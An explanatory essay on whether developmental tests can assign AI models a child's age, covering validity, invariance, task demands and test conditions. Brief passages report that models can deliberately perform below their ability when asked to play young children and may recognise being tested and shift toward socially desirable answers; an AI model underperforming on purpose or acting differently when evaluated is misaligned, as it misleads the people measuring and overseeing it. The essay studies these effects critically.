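A high correlation between two tests shows that models with higher scores on one tend to have higher scores on the other, but a model's two scores may still match different ages. GPT-5 was near the top of the models on both of these KidGym tests, yet it scored 99% on one and 41% on the other, while people scored 100% on both. A general factor can therefore support an overall ranking of models without supporting a comparison with children of a single age.

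The correlation is also high partly because the models differ so much in size and quality. In a group of children aged 3 to 12, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation is much weaker. A group that ranges from a model with 7 billion parameters to GPT-5 will likewise show a strong correlation between almost any two tests. A more demanding check would test whether abilities still correlate among models of similar overall strength. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had opposite results on vocabulary and picture grouping, which suggests that they may not, although two models tested once aren't enough to establish this.

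The strength of the correlation also depends on which tests researchers choose, as Li and colleagues' mixed results for early concepts showed.

Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that being good at one thing often predicts a person's ability at similar things, but not an AI's. Models' scores correlate too often for this to hold as a general rule, but it is a good warning against assuming that a model's "age" on one test will hold on another. Parents can guess a good deal about a six-year-old they have never met because most six-year-olds can do many of the same things, whereas a model with an age equivalent of six on one test may be far above or below that on the next.

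A separate age range for each ability would be more informative than an overall age. For GPT-5.4, the ranges would be "below 7 for visual reasoning and above 16 for verbal ability", reported with the prompt and date. If all the ranges agreed, one age would be a reasonable summary.

### Asking a model to play a child

A model's apparent age may also depend on the age it is asked to imitate. *Advanced AI can mimic human development stages, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a PLOS ONE paper in which Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged 1 to 6 in 1,296 trials. They gave the models false-belief tasks like the story about Maxi's chocolate.

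The models gave longer and more complex answers when they played older children. The researchers measured length by counting letters and complexity by estimating Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a text can be reproduced. A long text can therefore count as simple if it is repetitive. The models also solved more of the false-belief tasks when they played older children, so they could perform below their ability when asked to play a younger child.

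GPT-4 often answered too accurately for the youngest ages it imitated, which the researchers attribute to its training on human feedback. Marklová suggests that training a model to be a helpful assistant limits how varied its answers can be. A real one-year-old couldn't answer a question about Maxi in words, so the youngest characters were partly invented.

Shen and colleagues found that a plain age label in the prompt had much less effect. GPT-5.4's share of points didn't rise steadily with the stated age. The rank correlation between the two was −0.40, but with only four ages this is weak evidence of any trend.

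The two studies differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. Milička and colleagues used younger ages, older models and a task that young children are known to fail, and a model could have learned about that failure from text on child development. There is much less text about how a ten-year-old and a thirteen-year-old differ on a symbol-matching test. GPT-4's excess accuracy also fits Shen and colleagues' explanation that models favor correct answers over staying in character. If later training has strengthened this tendency, newer models may respond less to an age label.

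Shen and colleagues then tried stronger instructions. They collected speech and writing from children and adolescents, measured features such as sentence length and vocabulary, and had a language model turn the results into "skill cards" for four age groups. The cards limited the words and reasoning steps a model should use and described typical mistakes. Other controls imitated a shorter memory by hiding information from earlier pages or adding noise to it.

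With this guidance, GPT-5.4's share of points rose steadily with age, from 41% for ages 6–8 to 50% for ages 15–17. The other three proprietary models' shares also generally rose, but the two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, showed no clear rise. Shen and colleagues think the instructions can simply make a weaker model fail.

A steady rise doesn't show that a model resembles children, however. A perfect imitation of the average child would score about 100 on every ability at every age. GPT-5.4's overall score for the oldest group was 101, but that combined 139 for verbal ability, 167 for working memory and 52 for both visual reasoning and speed. Shen and colleagues mainly analysed scores, so it's also unclear whether the model made the same mistakes as children of each age.

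### Measuring what a model can do

Marklová told Dolan that models can pretend to be less intelligent than they are, and that people may therefore underestimate them for a long time. In the experiment, the researchers asked the models to play children, so the low scores show that models can follow such a request, not that they hide abilities on their own initiative. The experiment does support a narrower concern, that a researcher could make a similar request by accident, for example by copying the friendly instructions from a children's test.

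Even mentioning children could affect a chatbot's answers. Before the main test, Demetriou and colleagues told the chatbots about a paper on how language models solve "problems given to children and adolescents". The remark probably did little harm, since scores reached 90%, but only a second run without it could confirm that.

ChildAgentEval has the same gap, since every prompt contained an age or an age-based skill card. The age label may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores by a similar amount at all four ages, which would produce the same flat pattern as no effect. GPT-5.4 scored 131 when it was asked to be seven and compared with seven-year-olds, so the score isn't a clean measure of what the model can do. To measure that, researchers should leave age and role-play out of the prompt, then add an age label in a separate run to see whether the score changes.

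### Does a tutor need to think like a child?

The ability to adjust to a child's age is useful in itself for a model that teaches children. Shen and colleagues argue that a tutor's correct explanation can still fail if it uses adult abstractions the child can't follow or doesn't address the child's confusion. They base this on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can't yet do alone but can do with help.

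This is a good argument for adapting explanations, but not for giving the tutor a child's limits. A good primary school teacher speaks simply but still has an adult's memory and knowledge of arithmetic. A tutor that worked like a seven-year-old would make the same mistakes as one. Such mistakes are more useful in a simulated pupil, which trainee teachers could practise with or developers could use to test a tutor.

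Language, the part a tutor most needs to adjust, was also the easiest to control. With the skill cards, GPT-5.4's score for language complexity rose from 0.09 at age 7 to 0.38 at age 16. The score combines seven measures, including answer length, variety of words and use of words such as "because". Several of these tend to rise with answer length, so the increase may partly reflect longer answers at the older ages. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether children understood the simpler answers better or learned more from them.

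A tutor also can't decide how to teach a particular child from age alone. Two seven-year-olds can be years apart in reading, and the stronger reader may be behind in arithmetic. The tutor would do better to start from the child's age and then adjust each subject according to the child's answers.

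## When does the same score mean the same ability in a child and a model?

Equal scores show equal ability only if the test measures that ability in both the child and the model. Psychologists have evidence that many children's tests measure the intended ability in children, but researchers need separate evidence for models. Their checks so far, mostly on personality questionnaires, have had poor results.

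### A test validated on children

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Nobody can directly observe an ability such as understanding beliefs, so the evidence must be indirect. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability but not with scores on tests of unrelated abilities, and they should predict what people do outside the test.

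AI researchers often publish benchmarks without evidence that they measure the intended ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Psychologists validated children's tests on children, so their work doesn't show that a model's score measures the same ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving human tests to a model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

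Before comparing two groups' scores, psychologists check for measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a simple formula for the score on one item:

X = α + λξ + ε.

Here ξ is the test-taker's ability, λ is how strongly the item score depends on that ability, α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε is noise. A test is invariant if test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. If α is higher for models than for children and λ is the same, a model will on average outscore an equally able child on that item.

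An age equivalent compares a model's score with children's averages, so the test's loadings (λ) and intercepts (α) both have to be the same for the model and the children. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), direct comparisons between groups can't be interpreted until researchers have shown that these match.

A made-up mathematics test shows what can go wrong. A child gets 90% of the counting questions right and 10% of the fractions, and a model does the reverse:

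| Questions in the test | Child | Model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 counting, 10 fractions | 50% | 50% |
| 15 counting, 5 fractions | 70% | 30% |

The equal scores in the top row depend entirely on the mix of questions. LEVANTE-bench's mathematics task has a milder form of this problem, since children had most trouble with multiplication and fractions while models had most trouble counting objects in pictures. Adding more counting questions to the test would change a model's age equivalent, even if the model stayed the same.

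### What happened with questionnaires

Personality questionnaires usually include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". A model that agrees with every statement, answering 4 out of 5 each time, scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, which is scored in reverse. Its average of 3 is close to the human average, even though it gave the same answer to both statements.

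Response habits often affect models' test scores. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a set of personality and risk-taking tests. A tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option, whatever the question, accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of three models in which the habit of agreeing shifted answers by up to 1.5 points.

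These results are less concerning for children's ability tests, which have right answers, because a model that always agrees or always picks option A will get many items wrong. This source of error is easier to control, but others may still be large.

Checking invariance directly is also hard, because the usual methods compare two large samples of test-takers. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed whether one model counts as an individual or a population. A public leaderboard they cite lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a handful of originals, so it includes fewer than 4,500 independent test-takers.

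A line-tracing puzzle for children can show that a model takes a wrong turn at a crossing, whether or not the puzzle measures the same thing in a six-year-old. For children's tests, then, Sühr and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and design new ones. But without invariance, researchers can't treat the model's score as an age.

### Competence and performance

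Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

Firestone gives the example of babies and gravity. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they look longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. If the longer look reflects knowledge of gravity, which some psychologists dispute, babies may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

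Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who grew up among people. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This result is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

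Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair", and supports each with an experiment on image recognition.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make a neural network mistake a cat for a dog. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. The altered cats now had dog-like features that people could see, and people who saw the pictures briefly also called them dogs. So some of the original difference between people and networks had come from the limits of the human eye.

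Researchers can also test people under the machine's constraints. Networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which is less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they picked the network's label more often than chance.

The remaining method is to fit the task to the child and the model separately. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch shrinks slightly more. Networks' accuracy fell only gradually when researchers chose the patches to suit people, but it dropped as sharply as people's when the patches were chosen to suit networks.

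Some differences between people and models remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but did little better than chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Firestone found no plausible obstacle that would explain the networks' failure. The finding applies to the image classifiers of 2018, which were much simpler than today's vision-language models.

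Firestone also notes that a small child would almost certainly score badly on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely a network resembles the brain, despite having a human brain.

### When the task hides the ability

Adding a task demand to a test is different from making the test harder. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, while word problems also require reading.

Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models had to complete grids of digits like this:

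| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The middle digit stays the same along each row, and every row uses the same three first digits and the same three last digits, so the answer is 8 2 3. In the more demanding version, a model had to write the missing digits. In the less demanding one, Hu and Frank gave it a set of possible answers and checked whether it assigned the highest probability to the right one.

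The experiment measured the gap between choosing an answer and writing one in log odds, where a score of p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a small model gets 60% right by choosing and 30% by writing. Its gap is 0.41 − (−0.85), or about 1.25. A larger model that gets 90% and 80% has a gap of about 0.81. In the experiment, the gap shrank as models got larger (z = 2.631, p = 0.009). A researcher who only had the models write their answers would therefore have underestimated the small ones most.

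Guessing may explain part of this. A model that knows nothing will sometimes choose the right option but will hardly ever write the right digits, and this affects weak models most. Hu and Frank's other experiments suggest that guessing isn't the whole explanation. They found the same pattern for predicting the last word of a passage, which they scored by comparing probabilities instead of counting right answers (p = 0.005). They also found it for judging grammar, where guessing would give 50% with either method, but that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The pattern wasn't statistically significant on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

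The test method also affects when an ability seems to appear. Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints of the model OLMo 7B on the digit grids. Early in training, its score rose faster when it chose an answer than when it had to write one. Similarly, babies of 6 to 9 months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word.

These models were from 2024 or earlier and lacked the extra training that makes a chatbot follow instructions. Such simple demands probably lower the scores of the leading 2026 models less. But researchers often compare young children with small models, which are the most likely to be matched to a younger age than their abilities warrant.

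### When text does part of the work

A model can also pass a test without overcoming the difficulty the test poses for children. This easily happens when researchers turn a picture or a hands-on task into text.

In Piaget's number task, a child has to resist the impression that the longer row contains more tokens. A text version might say that the experimenter spread out the tokens without adding any. This removes the misleading visual impression and states the one fact that matters. A correct answer shows that the model can draw a conclusion from the description, but a child who fails the original task might be able to do that too.

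Writing out a false-belief task changes it in a similar way. A child who watches the scene with dolls has to notice and remember that Sally left before Anne moved the ball. A model reads this in a written story, which leaves out most of the irrelevant details. Dhole acknowledges that pictures might suit this task and the blicket detector better than multiple-choice text. Dhole's blicket questions also cover less than the original experiments, because they don't test whether a model can distinguish a machine that needs one object from one that needs two.

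A test can also lose its social setting when it is given to a model. When an adult deliberately rearranges the tokens and repeats the question, a child may take this as a hint that the answer has changed. Psychologists have tested this explanation by making the rearrangement look accidental. A model that is given the question once, with no adult present, doesn't receive the same hint.

Converting a visual task to text can make it easier or harder for a model. Replacing colours with number codes in a visual puzzle encouraged models to do arithmetic, and a written story may leave out something a child could see at a glance. Researchers therefore can't correct for conversion by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

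A model has probably also been trained on text about these tests, including how they are scored. Even if it hasn't seen the particular items, it may recognise that it is being tested and answer differently as a result. Children also try to please adults, but they don't know how the test is scored. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites a 2024 study in which models' questionnaire answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more questions. The effect was larger in more capable models.

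*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that an exam can test a person with a few questions because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and the examiner can choose questions that reveal those misunderstandings. A three-year-old who doesn't understand false beliefs, for example, will nearly always say that Maxi will look in the drawer. If models misunderstand the concept in other ways, they may answer the same questions correctly and still lack it.

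In one study, seven models had to define 32 concepts, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy", and then use them. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it, and just as often at editing one. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When the models had to say whether an example fitted the concept, the reported failure rate was 55%, but on a scale where guessing counts as 100%, so they got roughly 27% of these questions wrong.

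The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. This is doubtful for some of the tasks, since many students can define a sonnet but would struggle to write one. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The general point still applies to developmental milestones. A milestone is useful because a child who reaches it can usually do related things too, and researchers have to check whether the same is true of a model.

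### Unequal conditions

Even with the same questions, a child and a model take a test under very different conditions:

| | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Gets tired and bored | Can answer thousands of items |
| Time | Often a fixed session | Often a limit on the length of the answer |
| Attempts | Usually one per item | Often ten or more |
| Instructions | Often a demonstration and help from an adult | Usually one written prompt |
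| Practice | Depends on home and school | May include many similar puzzles in training |
| Body | Has to point, reach or tap, and has handled objects | Usually has no body |

LEVANTE-bench has several of these differences. Children took a shorter, adaptive test, while models got every item. Tan and colleagues limited open models to 1,024 tokens per answer and commercial ones to 2,048, so a model that needed 1,500 tokens to reach the right answer could pass if it was commercial but fail if it was open. They also switched on extended reasoning for models that offered it.

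Extra attempts are harmless if researchers average them, as Tan and colleagues did. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right on each run, its average over many runs will be about 60%. If researchers take its most common answer from 11 runs on a question with two options, its chance of being marked correct rises to about 75%. If one correct answer in 11 is enough to pass, the model is almost certain to pass. A child who answers once should be compared only with the model's average.

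Practice can hide an ability or create the appearance of one. Many image classifiers label a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant", while people call it a cat. Firestone describes researchers retraining such networks on pictures whose texture didn't indicate the right answer. The networks began to classify by shape, so they had been able to use it all along, but their original training had never required it.

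Having no body can also both help and hurt a model's score. A model doesn't have to grasp a toy or reach around an obstacle, so it avoids some of the mistakes that make infants seem to know less than they do. But an infant has months of experience with objects that fall, roll and get stuck, while most models know about these only from text, pictures and video. Changing the prompt can't remove these differences.

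### How to separate the explanations

Matched controls can separate many of these explanations. Suppose researchers show a vision-language model Piaget's two rows of tokens, one of them spread out, and ask which has more. The checks below would help to explain either a right or a wrong answer:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It can't see the tokens clearly | Ask it to count each row | It miscounts |
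| The wording confuses it | Ask the same thing in other ways | The answer changes |
| It goes by length | Give the shorter row more tokens | It still picks the longer row |
| It has learned that the answer is "the same" | Add a token to one row while spreading it | It still says "the same" |

If the model counts correctly but consistently answers, across several wordings, that the longer row has more, a lack of understanding becomes a much more likely explanation. If it passes every version, it is unlikely to be relying on memory of the textbook answer.

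The errors are informative too. Young children tend to pick the longer row, so a model that often picks the shorter one isn't making the same mistake.

To show why a model fails, versions of a task should differ in one demand at a time. Dhole's benchmark has 11 versions of each question, which helps to show whether a model depends on particular wording, but not whether it has trouble with memory or with the concept. One task gives two comparisons, such as A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, and tests whether the model can work out that A is bigger than C. Young children can succeed at this if they get help remembering the comparisons. The weaker of Dhole's two small models got only one of 11 questions right even though both comparisons were in the text, so it probably didn't fail because it forgot them, as young children do.

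Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the extra skills separately, for example by testing whether a model can produce the required answer format before scoring its reasoning. Children should also take the new versions of the test.

### Does it matter how a model gets the answer?

Someone who only wants to predict what a system will do, such as an engineer who needs it to read wiring diagrams, might reply that it doesn't matter how the system does it.

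A test score can predict how well a system will do on future work that resembles the test. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind, whether or not it understands the subject. Tests can also rank models without measuring a human ability. Sühr and colleagues cite research in which image classifiers kept their order when researchers rebuilt the test from new pictures, although their accuracy changed. But such rankings are reliable only among models trained on the same data, so they don't support comparing a model with a child.

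When a model's score is reported as an age, people may predict behaviour that the test didn't measure, for example that a model with a six-year-old's understanding of others will notice when a friend is upset. Research connects children's test scores to their everyday behaviour, but a model's scores can fail to predict its behaviour even when they are fairly consistent. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability. But according to Sühr and colleagues, the models' ranking on the tests didn't match their behaviour on related practical tasks, so even someone who cares only about behaviour should reject those tests.

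Researchers could instead test more kinds of behaviour, and often should. But as Hu and colleagues point out, nobody can test everything that an understanding of other minds makes possible. Knowing how a model reaches its answers helps to predict what it will do in untested cases. How it does so therefore matters much more for a companion that a child might talk to about anything than for a program that will only read diagrams like those in its test.

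### What to state before naming an age

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires a report with a human baseline to state how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, the conditions of their test and how it differed from the AI's. A comparison with children needs the same details and some others. Before it names an age, a report should state:

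- the ability that the test is meant to measure, and what else the task requires;
- the model's exact version, the date, the prompt, any tools and the limit on answer length;
- how many children of each age took the test, where they live, their language and how the researchers recruited them;
- every difference between the children's test and the model's, including pictures turned into text, help and number of attempts;
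- whether the items or close copies were public before the model's training ended, and how it did on new ones;
- the results of the control questions, and whether the model and the children found the same items hard and made the same errors;
- the range of ages that fits the score, allowing for differences between runs, prompts and children.
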